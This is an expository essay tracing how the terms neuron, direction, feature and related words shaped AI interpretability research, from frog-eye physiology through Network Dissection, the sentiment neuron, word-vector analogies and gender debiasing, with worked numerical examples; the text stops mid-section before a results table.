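# How the basic terms of AI interpretability changed, and how they steered research

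## Six terms and how a definition can direct research

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain how trained neural networks turn inputs into outputs. Engineers specify how a network learns, but they do not choose what it learns, and training produces a very large collection of numbers without documentation. To explain a network, researchers have to decide what its parts are before asking what the parts do. They have mostly done this with six terms: neuron, direction, feature, circuit, mechanism and, for language models, simulacrum. Most of these came from other fields, and several have changed meaning. The changes matter because researchers tend to look for what their terms name. A researcher who takes the neuron to be the unit of meaning will catalogue neurons, and may never check whether the meaning is somewhere else.

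### The parts of a network

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. Each layer consists of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight set during training, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero.

For example, a layer of two neurons might receive the pair (2, 1). The first neuron has weights 1 and 2, so its total is 2 + 2 = 4. The second has weights 2 and −1, so its total is 4 − 1 = 3. The layer's activations are therefore (4, 3). For the input (0, 4), the totals are 8 and −4. ReLU turns the −4 into zero, so the activations are (8, 0).

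Each pair of activations is a point on a plane with one axis per neuron, called the layer's activation space. Real layers have thousands of neurons, but the geometry works the same way. A direction in the space is a weighted combination of neurons. With weights 0.6 and 0.8, the point (4, 3) has a value of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8 along the direction, and the point (8, 0) also has a value of 4.8. So two inputs with quite different neuron activations can have the same value along a direction.

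Current language models are mostly transformers, a type of network that cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one. That running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ as a sum:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h′_ℓ is the stream after the layer's attention heads have added their outputs. An attention head moves information between tokens. It assigns a weight to each token it has access to, with the weights adding up to 1, and adds the weighted sum of their vectors to the stream. If two tokens have the vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4) and the weights 0.75 and 0.25, the head adds (3, 1), which moves a stream at (4, 3) to (7, 4). The MLP is a block of neurons like the one above and processes each token separately.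 If it adds (−2, 0), the stream ends the layer at (5, 4).

The term "neuron" refers to a definite unit in a transformer's MLP, but to a nearly arbitrary axis in the residual stream. Inside the MLP, ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special. In the residual stream, as Barez and colleagues explain, no operation singles out an axis. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get the same outputs.

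Researchers often use two kinds of experiment, probes and ablations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a chosen property from activations. If a probe for French text has learned the weights 0.6 and 0.8 with a cut-off of 4, it classifies both of the points above as French. In an ablation, researchers remove or replace part of the activity to see how the network's behaviour changes. For example, setting the second neuron to zero turns (4, 3) into (4, 0) and lowers the weighted sum from 4.8 to 2.4. The experimenter then checks whether the output changes.

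These experiments support different claims, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) show in *Position* with the example of a model refusing harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, then refusal is decodable from that layer. But the model may not use that layer to refuse, since an earlier layer could encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. If overwriting the activations makes refusals rise or fall, that is better evidence, because it shows an effect. However, it shows that effect only under the conditions tested, and it does not establish that the experimenter has found *the* refusal mechanism. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues object that researchers use "feature", "circuit" and "mechanism" for both kinds of result, so researchers whose papers seem to agree may have measured different things.

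### The six terms in plain words

- A neuron is one unit of a layer, and so one axis of that layer's activation space.
- A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, drawn as a vector in activation space.
- A feature is either a property of the input, such as redness, or the thing inside the network that stands for it.
- A circuit is a part of the network's computational graph (the diagram of which component feeds which) that, researchers claim, carries out a particular computation.
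- A mechanism is an organised set of parts whose causal interactions produce a behaviour.
- A simulacrum is a character or process that a language model portrays in text, as distinct from the model itself. When a model writes lines for Sherlock Holmes, Holmes is the simulacrum.

Anyone who has a network's weights can list its neurons and compute any direction, so arguments about those two terms are over whether neurons and directions matter. Each of the other four terms implies a claim. Calling a set of attention heads a circuit, for example, implies that they do a job together. Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" for whatever in the network produces the behaviour, and "circuit" for a graph that describes the mechanism. "Mechanistic", the adjective in the field's usual name, has had several senses, one of which mainly refers to a particular research community.

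### Content and vehicle

"Feature" causes the most trouble. *Zoom In* (2020), an early statement of the programme, called features the fundamental unit of neural networks. But Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that researchers sometimes use the word for a piece of the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. On a road sign, the painted arrow is the vehicle and the bend ahead is the content.

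The distinction between content and vehicle separates questions that call for different experiments. Questions about content include whether language models represent causal facts about the world or only the statistics of words, and whether they represent anything about the person they are talking to. Questions about vehicles include when a representation lines up with a single neuron and when with a direction that combines several neurons, and how a network joins simple representations into complex ones. A further question is what ties a vehicle to its content. A direction that responds to every cat in a test set might stand for cats or for cat-shaped things, and the test set may contain no examples that distinguish the two.

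Williams and colleagues also take up the philosopher David Chalmers's point that generic talk of features obscures how varied content can be. A network could represent an object, a property, or a whole proposition, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Researchers don't yet know whether models build propositions out of smaller parts, or how. The loose use of "feature" may have led researchers to overlook this question, though its difficulty would also explain much of the neglect.

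Definitions from 2026 still differ. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions that correspond to interpretable concepts, so a feature is the vehicle. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a paper on how networks lose old skills as they learn new ones, instead reserves "feature" for the pattern in the input. It calls the direction a "feature vector" and the number that measures how strongly the pattern is present a "feature activation". A feature vector of (0.6, 0.8) with an activation of 5 contributes (3, 4) to the layer. Joshi and colleagues call any subspace of the representation a feature, whether or not it is meaningful. Barez and colleagues require a feature to be a geometric structure that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour.

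The choice of definition affects what researchers have to do. Under Joshi and colleagues' definition, a network has endless features before anyone runs an experiment, and the work is to find out which of them matter. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, nothing counts as a feature until someone has intervened on it. Researchers also disagree about whether people must be able to understand a feature. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on these assumptions, notes that if features are simply the intermediate quantities of a computation, many of them might correspond to nothing a human could interpret. Barez and colleagues waver on this point. Their discussion ties features to human-interpretable concepts, but their formal definition covers concepts in general, which they allow may have no natural human description.

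### Red and blue eggs and cubes

Even the number of features in a network can depend on the definition. A toy example shows how. There are four kinds of object: blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes. A network looks at a picture and has to name the kind. Suppose that researchers have examined it on twenty pictures, five of each kind, and that at one layer (without ReLU, so that negative numbers can occur) the activations fall close to four points:

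| Object | Activations | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Red egg | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Blue cube | (−1, 1) | 0 |
| Blue egg | (−1, −1) | −2 |

They fall near these points, not exactly on them, because the network also picks up weaker clues. For example, a furry surface makes a blue egg slightly more likely.

One description has two features, redness (the first number) and cubeness (the second), which the next layer combines to choose a word. Two is the natural count for someone who thinks of features as variables in the program that the network runs and hopes to recover them, as a programmer hopes to recover the original variables by decompiling software.

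But the sums in the last column support another description. A cut-off at 1 picks out only red cubes, so the direction (1, 1) works as a red-cube detector, and similar slanted directions detect the other kinds. If features are classes of input that the network treats alike, there are four. One can even count twenty, a feature for each picture. If the network will only ever see those twenty pictures, that account is complete, because it gets every one of them right. Some knowledge may have no shorter description than one feature per item. For example, a model that knows the birthdays of celebrities has probably just memorised them.

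Each count suggests a different experiment. A researcher who counts two features would change the first number from −1 to 1 and leave the second alone, which should turn a blue egg into a red egg and a blue cube into a red cube. A researcher who counts four would collect many pictures of each kind and check that the network behaves alike within a kind, which is a sensible way to look for pictures that fool it. A researcher who counts twenty would examine the pictures one at a time, which would teach them nothing about how the network handles a new picture.

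Part of the disagreement between two and four is about the network rather than taste, and an experiment can settle that part. Suppose someone ablates the red-cube direction, removing whatever part of the activations lies along (1, 1). In the layout above, red cubes and blue eggs both move to (0, 0), because they sit at opposite ends of the same line, while red eggs and blue cubes stay where they were. In a larger layer that gave each kind its own independent direction, the same ablation would leave blue eggs unchanged.

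Williams and colleagues doubt that a network must have one true decomposition, and propose judging decompositions by how well they serve the purposes of causal understanding, prediction and intervention. That seems right, as long as readers don't take it to mean that all descriptions predict the same results.

### Concepts as tools of investigation

Philosophers and historians of science have studied how concepts direct research in older fields. In *Concepts as Tools in the Experimental Generation of Knowledge in Cognitive Neuropsychology*, Feest (2010) asks how scientists conceive of an object when they know little about it, and what role that conception plays in the research. The example is implicit memory, which shows in what people do without their consciously recalling anything. Feest proposes treating concepts as research tools, and bases the account on operationism, the practice in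 psychology of tying a concept to a procedure for measuring it. Feest and Steinle's *Scientific Concepts and Investigative Practice* (2012) collects work by scholars who take concepts, rather than theories, as the unit of analysis and study how researchers form and use them during ongoing research.

Ingo Brigandt, a philosopher of biology, argues in *How are biology concepts used and transformed* that one function of a concept is to set an agenda by marking out what future work should explain. On this view, a concept can guide research before anyone knows whether it is accurate. Brigandt's 2012 chapter, *The dynamics of scientific concepts*, adds that a field's aims and standards of evidence influence how its knowledge develops. If so, words and research influence each other, and a definition may change because people want to find out something different.

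Nor is vagueness always a fault. Historians have called the gene a "concept in flux" and a fuzzy or boundary concept, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, and genetics did not stall for want of a sharp definition. Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, make the case for "strategic ambiguity" from the default mode network, a set of brain regions that grow less active when a person turns to a task. The name left open whether the regions process information about the self or retrieve memories of past events, and so it encouraged researchers to pursue several hypotheses instead of settling early on one. Haueis and Margulies do not think that this can go on for ever. A concept should in the end identify a property that matters for the field's goals, and the original definition, which rested on how the brain uses oxygen, failed to set these regions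 apart from the rest of the brain. (The property they put forward comes from Margulies's own earlier work, so they are not neutral on that point.)

The defence applies only partly to "feature". The rival accounts of the default mode network were in print, and people knew they were rivals. When a word covers both vehicle and content, people can mistake a result about one for a result about the other, and then nobody notices that there is a rival account to test.

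### How to tell whether a definition steered research

A resemblance between a definition and an experiment is weak evidence that the definition prompted the experiment, so the first step is to check their dates. A definition that appeared after an experiment cannot have prompted it, though it may have changed how people interpreted the result.

An experiment can also presuppose a definition of "feature". A laboratory that treats each kind of object as a feature might train four probes on the egg-and-cube network, one for each kind, and report four features when all four probes work. The design could not have led it to report two. If the laboratory had also tried the colour edit, the result could have counted against its definition.

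It also matters whether anyone had stated a rival hypothesis, and whether the tools of the day could have tested it. The colour edit needs only the activations and a way to overwrite them. If the colour-and-shape account had been in print for four years, and every laboratory could have run the edit in an afternoon, it would be reasonable to suspect that the vocabulary caused the delay. If nobody could overwrite activations until the third year, most of the delay would be due to the lack of tools.

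A long delay before anyone tests a rival idea is weak evidence by itself that a definition steered research. Researchers may also have lacked computing power, access to a model's weights, a dataset or interest. The evidence would be stronger if they took up the idea soon after someone redefined the term, with no new tool appearing in between.

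## The neuron as the unit of meaning, up to 2019

The neuron was the first of the six terms that researchers treated as a unit of meaning. The idea that one cell stands for one thing is older than deep learning and came from physiologists who recorded from single nerve cells in animals.

### From the frog's eye to the neuron doctrine

Physiologists had studied the frog's eye with small spots of light. Keffer Hartline had found that some fibres of the optic nerve respond when a spot comes on, some when it goes off and some to both. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) suspected that spots were a poor stimulus. If the eye detects patterns, laws based on spots could be true but misleading, because a spot also has an edge, a size and a curvature. So they placed an aluminium hemisphere in front of a frog and used a magnet to move objects around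 the hemisphere's inner surface, while an electrode recorded from a single fibre. For each fibre, they looked for the stimulus that caused the most activity, and then for the aspect of that stimulus that mattered, so that changing everything else made little difference.

Lettvin and colleagues found four kinds of fibre, which detected sharp edges, small convex shapes, moving edges and dimming. The convexity detectors responded best to a small dark object that came into view, stopped and then moved about intermittently, and the researchers were tempted to call them "bug perceivers".

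Horace Barlow, who had also worked on the frog's retina, recalled that neither he nor Hartline believed much of this at first. But by 1969, in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, he was describing the cells as performing "feature extraction", which engineers had come to see as the first step in recognising patterns. So "feature", meaning a property of the input, was already tied to the single cell.

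Lettvin and colleagues had limited their interpretation to the frog, but David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the mammalian visual cortex that respond to a small bar or edge. In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), Barlow turned such findings into a "neuron doctrine" with five dogmas. One is that the nervous system should be studied at the level of the cell, because behaviour depends on how cells interact. Another is that the senses represent a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. At the highest level, each neuron would stand for something about as complex as the meaning of a word.

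Under Barlow's doctrine, few cells are active, but more than one. The one-cell version is known as the "grandmother cell" idea, after a hypothetical cell that fires only for a person's grandmother. Lettvin coined the phrase around 1969, and for years people used it mainly in jokes and as a straw man.

### Distributed representation

The rival idea is that a network represents a concept by a pattern of activity across many units. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues set it out for artificial networks in 1986. In such a distributed code, one can't tell what a unit's activity means without also looking at the other units, whereas in a local code that unit alone is enough.

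Suppose three units represent a cat as (1, 1, 0), a dog as (1, 0, 1) and a horse as (0, 1, 1). No single unit stands for cats. The first unit is on for both cats and dogs, so the other units are needed to tell them apart. But the first unit still has a plain meaning, which is "household pet". The second unit is on for cats and horses, a group that is hard to describe.

So a network can spread a concept over several units and still have some units that people can interpret. According to Barez and colleagues, a second paper by Hinton from 1986 found roughly this in a network that learned distributed representations of concepts, where single neurons encoded interpretable features of those concepts. Experiments still had to show how often single neurons match something people have a word for, and whether those neurons are more important to the network.

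### How to excite an artificial neuron

Computer vision researchers adopted the physiologists' unit, the neuron, and much of their method. They worked mostly with convolutional networks, in which a neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image, producing a grid of activations. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus (2014) examined AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that helped start the deep learning boom. They found that early layers detected edges and deeper layers responded to more complex patterns.

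The habit came from computer vision as well as neuroscience. Older vision systems used features that engineers had designed by hand, such as a histogram of colours, so each feature had a clear meaning. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, point out that researchers applied the same reasoning to the hidden units of networks, which nobody had designed.

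The simplest way to study a neuron is to run many images through the network and look at the ones that excite it most. Feature visualization instead constructs an image for the purpose. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues described a version of it in 2009 under the name activation maximization, and Chris Olah and colleagues made it widely known with a series of studies that began in 2017. Training adjusts a network's weights to suit its images, whereas here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. One starts with an image x, often random noise, and works out how the neuron's activation a would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Then one moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats:

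x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

Here η is the size of the step. For a neuron with weights 1 and 2 and an image of two pixels, (1, 1), the activation is 1 + 2 = 3. Brightening the second pixel raises the activation twice as much as brightening the first, so the gradient is (1, 2). A step of size 0.5 gives the image (1.5, 2), with an activation of 5.5. Further steps would raise the activation without limit, so the image needs a constraint, such as a fixed sum of squared pixels. Under that constraint, the image with the highest activation has pixels in the ratio 1 to 2, the same as the weights.

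In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so different starting points can lead to different pictures. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) made use of this to look for the different kinds of image that excite one neuron. For some hidden neurons, though, the optimisation kept producing the same hybrid wherever it began, such as a yellow dog merged with a bathtub. (Researchers later called neurons with several unrelated meanings polysemantic.)

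Feature visualization produces an image that maximizes a single number, which can be the activation of a neuron or of any other direction in a layer. With 256 neurons in a layer, a researcher has 256 images to make, but there are infinitely many directions, and the method doesn't help choose among them. The convenience of a finite list was probably part of the neuron's appeal, whatever researchers believed about meaning.

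### Are neurons better than random directions?

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether individual neurons are especially meaningful. They compared the held-out images that most activated a neuron with those that had the highest values along a random direction in the same layer's activation space. In both a handwritten-digit classifier and AlexNet, the images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the images for a neuron. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole and not in individual neurons.

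They judged the rows of images by eye, without a score, which left too much room for interpretation. One caption describes a neuron as "sensitive to upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", and a viewer who can join different descriptions with "or" will find a theme in almost any row of digits.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the viewer's judgement with a calculated score. They combined five datasets into Broden, which has labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, materials, objects and scenes, mostly marked pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they highlighted the parts of each image where its activation was in the top 0.5% of its values across the dataset. The score for a concept is the area where the highlighted and labelled regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover. If a neuron highlights 100 pixels, lamps cover 300 and 30 pixels are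 in both, the score is 30/370, or about 0.08. A neuron with a score above 0.04 counts as a detector for that concept. This standard is lenient, since 70 of the 100 highlighted pixels in the example aren't lamps, but Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds left the ranking of networks unchanged.

They then took the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, and rotated the axes at random. Each new axis was a mixture of the old neurons but, as with the residual stream, the rotation lost no information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it by less. If meaningful directions were equally common everywhere, the number should have stayed about the same.

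*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the work, repeated the full rotation ten times each on networks trained on scenes and on objects, and the count dropped for both. It also confirmed that the rotated layer was just as useful. When the layers above it were retrained, accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% without the rotation.

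Both groups used AlexNet, so the type of network does not explain why they disagree. In the previous section's layout of red and blue eggs and cubes, the first neuron tracks redness, and the slanted direction (1, 1) is highest for red cubes. The top five pictures for the slanted direction are all red cubes, so a reader shown only those pictures would see a clear pattern. But if the vocabulary contains only "red", "blue", "cube" and "egg", the redness neuron scores 1, because it picks out all ten red pictures and nothing else. The slanted direction, with its cut-off at 1, picks out five of the ten red pictures and scores 0.5, and it does no better on "cube". A direction that mixes hundreds of neurons matches any single word much less well.

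Zhou and colleagues found a mixture of neurons whose top images consistently showed heads, but whose score over the whole dataset was lower than the best single neuron's. So it can be true both that the top images for a random direction often look coherent and that neurons match named concepts across a dataset more often than random directions do. A handful of top images was not enough to support Szegedy and colleagues' conclusion that single units are not special.

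Network Dissection defines interpretability as alignment with human concepts and measures it one neuron at a time, so a network that kept each concept on a separate direction would score very badly if those directions did not line up with individual neurons. Bau and colleagues knew that earlier work had matched concepts to combinations of neurons, but they set this aside because they wanted to measure how far networks separate concepts into single units. The rotation experiment also compares neurons only with random directions, so it does not show that the neuron is the best direction for a concept. One could have searched for better directions with the same labelled images.

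Bau and colleagues also found that batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, sharply reduced the number of detectors, while accuracy was 50.5% with it and 50.0% without. They described this as a loss of interpretability, but guessed that it happened because the technique lets a network rotate its axes freely during training. If so, the network may still have represented all the same concepts in directions that don't line up with individual neurons, and counting neurons could not distinguish that from a real loss.

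### The sentiment neuron

Researchers extended the study of individual neurons from image networks to language models. By 2015 they had found neurons that tracked line lengths, brackets and quotation marks, according to *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023). The most famous example came from OpenAI in 2017.

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. A recurrent network reads text in order and updates its units as it goes. They then trained a simple classifier on the units' final values to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The classifier was penalised for using many units, and they noticed that it used surprisingly few. On IMDB film reviews, a cut-off on the most predictive unit alone gave 92.30% accuracy, compared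 with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that almost all of the model's information about sentiment was in that one unit.

They also fixed the unit's value while the model wrote. The model produced positive reviews with the unit at 1 and negative ones with it at −1, though some of the negative reviews still contained positive sentences.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, took the same model and trained classifiers with and without the famous unit. They reported the following accuracies, in per cent, on four sets of reviews:

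| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |

Deleting the neuron made almost no difference, and accuracy rose slightly on the first dataset. The neuron on its own did best on IMDB, the dataset Radford and colleagues used for their comparison. On the other three, it fell about three points short of the full set of neurons. Donnelly and Roegiest then trained 1,000 classifiers for the Stanford reviews, each on 100 randomly chosen neurons, and most of them beat the sentiment neuron.

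So the claim that one unit held nearly all the information about sentiment was wrong. The 0.58-point gap showed only that the other units added little once the classifier had that one. The other units contained much the same information, so sentiment in this model was both local and distributed.

Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from their classifiers' inputs but did not change the language model. Their result therefore concerns where sentiment can be decoded, not what the model uses, and it does not contradict the claim that the unit influences what the model writes. They also found a similar unit when they trained the model again, so the unit was not a fluke of one training run.

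They also questioned the label. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of each Stanford review cut the full classifier's accuracy from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to chance. When they averaged the units over the whole text instead of taking the final values, the added word had little effect. The final values therefore depend heavily on the last few words, and "sentiment of the review" overstates what they represent.

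### Whether selective neurons matter more

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether a network depends more on the neurons that are easy to label. They borrowed a measure from neuroscience. For each neuron, they took its average activation for the class that excites it most, μ_max, and its average over all the other classes, μ_rest:

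selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A neuron whose activation averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A neuron that responds only to cats has a selectivity of 1. The researchers then ablated neurons one at a time and measured how much worse the network did on test images.

In a network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, close to zero. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less. Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, removing selective neurons again did no more harm than removing others.

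Morcos and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and then removed more and more neurons. These networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the true labels, the five that generalised best also withstood the removal better than the five that generalised worst. Networks that memorise seem to depend more heavily on a few neurons. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective neurons, or making pictures that excite them, could be misleading.

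The warning is fair, but the evidence for it is narrower than it may seem. A neuron can have a clear meaning without being selective for one class. A wheel detector, for example, would get a low selectivity score because it responds to cars, buses and bicycles. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this kind of selectivity. Overall accuracy can also hide a neuron's importance to a single class. If a neuron mattered for only one of ImageNet's thousand classes, removing it would lower accuracy by at most about 0.1 percentage points. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) defended the study of single neurons on these more specific grounds, as a way to see which visual concepts matter for recognising each type of scene.

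### Questions that a catalogue of neurons leaves out

A catalogue has one entry per neuron, so it can't record a concept that several neurons represent together. Neuroscientists, whose field had supplied the neuron doctrine, were already studying such shared representations. Morcos and colleagues cite studies, several of them from 2013 and 2014, that found neurons carrying mixed information about many stimuli. Experimenters could decode what an animal was doing from populations of such neurons, even when no single neuron was very selective. Researchers had analysed artificial networks this way even earlier. Jeffrey Elman (1991) analysed how the whole hidden state of a small recurrent network changed as it processed a sentence, using a statistical method that finds the main directions of variation.

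A list of what each neuron responds to also does not explain what the neurons do with one another's outputs. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) came closer by testing whether a network that judges sentiment has units for negation. It measured how much of a prediction passed through each of 256 units and found three that mattered for the phrase "not good". To rule out that these three simply matched that phrase, it then ran the network on about 4,000 sentences to see where else they mattered. The paper still used the neuron as its unit of analysis, so the term "neuron" did not prevent researchers from studying computation.

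Treating the neuron as the unit of meaning seems to have influenced what researchers counted as success more than which ideas they could consider. Szegedy and colleagues had proposed in 2013 that a concept could be a direction across several neurons, and Bau and colleagues tested this numerically four years later, after assembling the labelled images they needed. But a score for single neurons cannot distinguish a concept represented this way from one the network lacks.

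Language researchers had less reason to treat the neuron as the unit of meaning. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field's terms, describes how these researchers studied single neurons alongside the geometry of word vectors and the information that probes could extract from whole layers. Szegedy and colleagues had pointed to word vectors as the stronger case against reading meaning from single neurons. Like the residual stream, a set of word vectors has no special axes, because rotating it leaves the relations between the words unchanged.

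## Directions in word vectors and probes, 2013 to 2020

Word vectors have no special axes, so language researchers studied the differences between vectors instead of the individual numbers in each vector. From 2013, they began to treat the directions of some of these differences as units of meaning.

### King, man, woman, queen

The best-known program for making word vectors is word2vec, which Google released in 2013. In its skip-gram version, training adjusts each word's vector so that it helps predict nearby words. Words that occur in similar contexts, such as "cat" and "dog", end up with similar vectors.

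The famous sum came from a different model. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found it in the vectors of a recurrent network. They assumed that all pairs of words with the same relation differ by the same offset. Suppose that vectors have only two numbers, and that man is (1, 1), woman (1, 4), king (5, 1) and queen (5, 4). Then

king − man + woman = (5, 1) − (1, 1) + (1, 4) = (5, 4)

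which is queen. The sum works because woman − man and queen − king are both (0, 3), so one direction stands for the change from male to female.

In practice, the sum doesn't exactly match any word's vector, so the program picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to it. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. On 8,000 grammar questions, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?", the best vectors gave the right word 39.6% of the time, whereas guessing would almost never succeed.

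Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, used such sums to evaluate word2vec. They wrote 19,544 questions, covering capitals and currencies as well as grammar, and aimed to design models that scored well on them. With the same training text, skip-gram correctly answered 55% of the questions about meaning, compared with 9% for the older recurrent network. The test therefore also influenced which models people used, and it favoured those in which this arithmetic worked. A follow-up, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), reported that Madrid − Spain + France gave a vector closer to Paris than to any other word, and concluded that simple arithmetic on vectors could produce "a non-obvious degree of language understanding".

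### What the analogy test measured

When the program searched for the nearest word, it skipped the three words in the question, which can change the answer. If the invented vectors have a third number, so that man is (1, 1, 0), king (5, 1, 0) and queen (5, 4, 0), but woman is (1, 2, 3), the two offsets are about equally long but far from parallel. The sum is (5, 2, 3), which has a cosine similarity of 0.86 to king and 0.84 to queen. King is the nearest word, and the program returns queen only because it skips king.

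Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, found that this was the normal case. When the question's own words were allowed as answers, the result was the word in king's position 93% of the time and the word in woman's position another 5%. Ignoring the offset and taking the nearest neighbour of the word in king's position gave the right plural for 70% of nouns. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still got 45% of the plurals right. A noun's plural is often its nearest neighbour, so correct answers to the plural questions were little evidence about directions.

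The algebra explains why. For vectors of length 1, as Levy and Goldberg (2014) showed in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, the sum picks the word x that maximises

cos(x, king) − cos(x, man) + cos(x, woman)

One large similarity term can outweigh the others. When given the task of finding the word that is to Baghdad as England is to London, the program returned Mosul instead of Iraq. Iraq is slightly more similar to England than Mosul is (0.153 against 0.130), but Mosul is much more similar to Baghdad (0.755 against 0.631).

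Levy and Goldberg also scored candidates by direction alone, looking for the word whose offset from king was most nearly parallel to woman − man. Accuracy fell from 54% to 9% on the grammar questions and from 63% to 15% on the word2vec questions. These drops somewhat overstate the weakness of direction alone, because searching the whole vocabulary this way will turn up feminine words that have nothing to do with royalty. On a third test, which supplied pairs of related words to rank, direction alone did better than the sum, with 45% against 38%. Levy and Goldberg also found that once they replaced the sum with a product, vectors made by counting neighbouring words, without a neural network, solved about as many analogies as word2vec, so the regularities were already in the text.

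Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, rejected offsets as a model of linguistic relations. The flaws in the analogy test did not prove that model false, however, and Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, built a better test. If countries occupy one region and capitals another, every offset from a country to a capital will point roughly the same way, even from France to Beijing. They therefore tested whether the offsets of true pairs were more parallel than those of shuffled pairs. The true pairs' offsets were more parallel in several popular sets of vectors, though the separation into regions may explain part of the analogy test's original success. Directions for relations did exist, but they were weaker than the analogy arithmetic had suggested. The idea later grew into the linear representation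 hypothesis, which extends it to features in general.

### The gender direction

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues used directions to look for prejudice in word2vec vectors trained on Google News. They computed the difference between the two vectors in each of ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son". The differences were not parallel, partly because words have several senses ("man" is also a verb, as in "man a station"), but a single direction accounted for most of their variation. They called it the gender direction, g. They also placed occupations along the line from "he" to "she" and found homemaker, nurse and receptionist at the "she" end and maestro, skipper and protege at the "he" end.

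To remove the bias from a word that ought to be neutral, they subtracted the part of its vector w that lies along g, and rescaled the rest to length 1:

w′ = (w − (w · g)g) / ‖w − (w · g)g‖

If g is (1, 0, 0) and the vector w for "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), then w · g is 0.6. Subtracting 0.6g from w leaves (0, 0.8, 0), which rescales to length 1 as (0, 1, 0). A further step made neutral words such as "babysit" equally distant from both members of pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather".

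The researchers then generated 150 analogies from "she" and "he" and had ten people judge each one. A majority of the judges found a gender stereotype in 19% of the analogies before the treatment and 6% after it. The program's completion of "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on standard tests of vector quality barely changed.

The analogy in the paper's title is weaker evidence of bias than it appears. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) allowed the program to answer with a word from the question, and its answer changed from "homemaker" to "computer programmer". Allowing this also lowered accuracy on the word2vec questions from 74% to 21%. Nissim and her colleagues did not doubt that the vectors contained bias, and the order of the occupations along the gender direction does not depend on whether such answers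 are allowed.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, asked how much of the bias the projection had removed. They also tested vectors from Zhao and colleagues (2018), whose training method pushed gender into the last number of each vector so that users could drop it. In one experiment, they took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, judged by the original vectors, and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters without telling it about gender. In another, they trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words to predict which way each one leaned, and tested it on 4,000 others. The table gives the accuracies in per cent:

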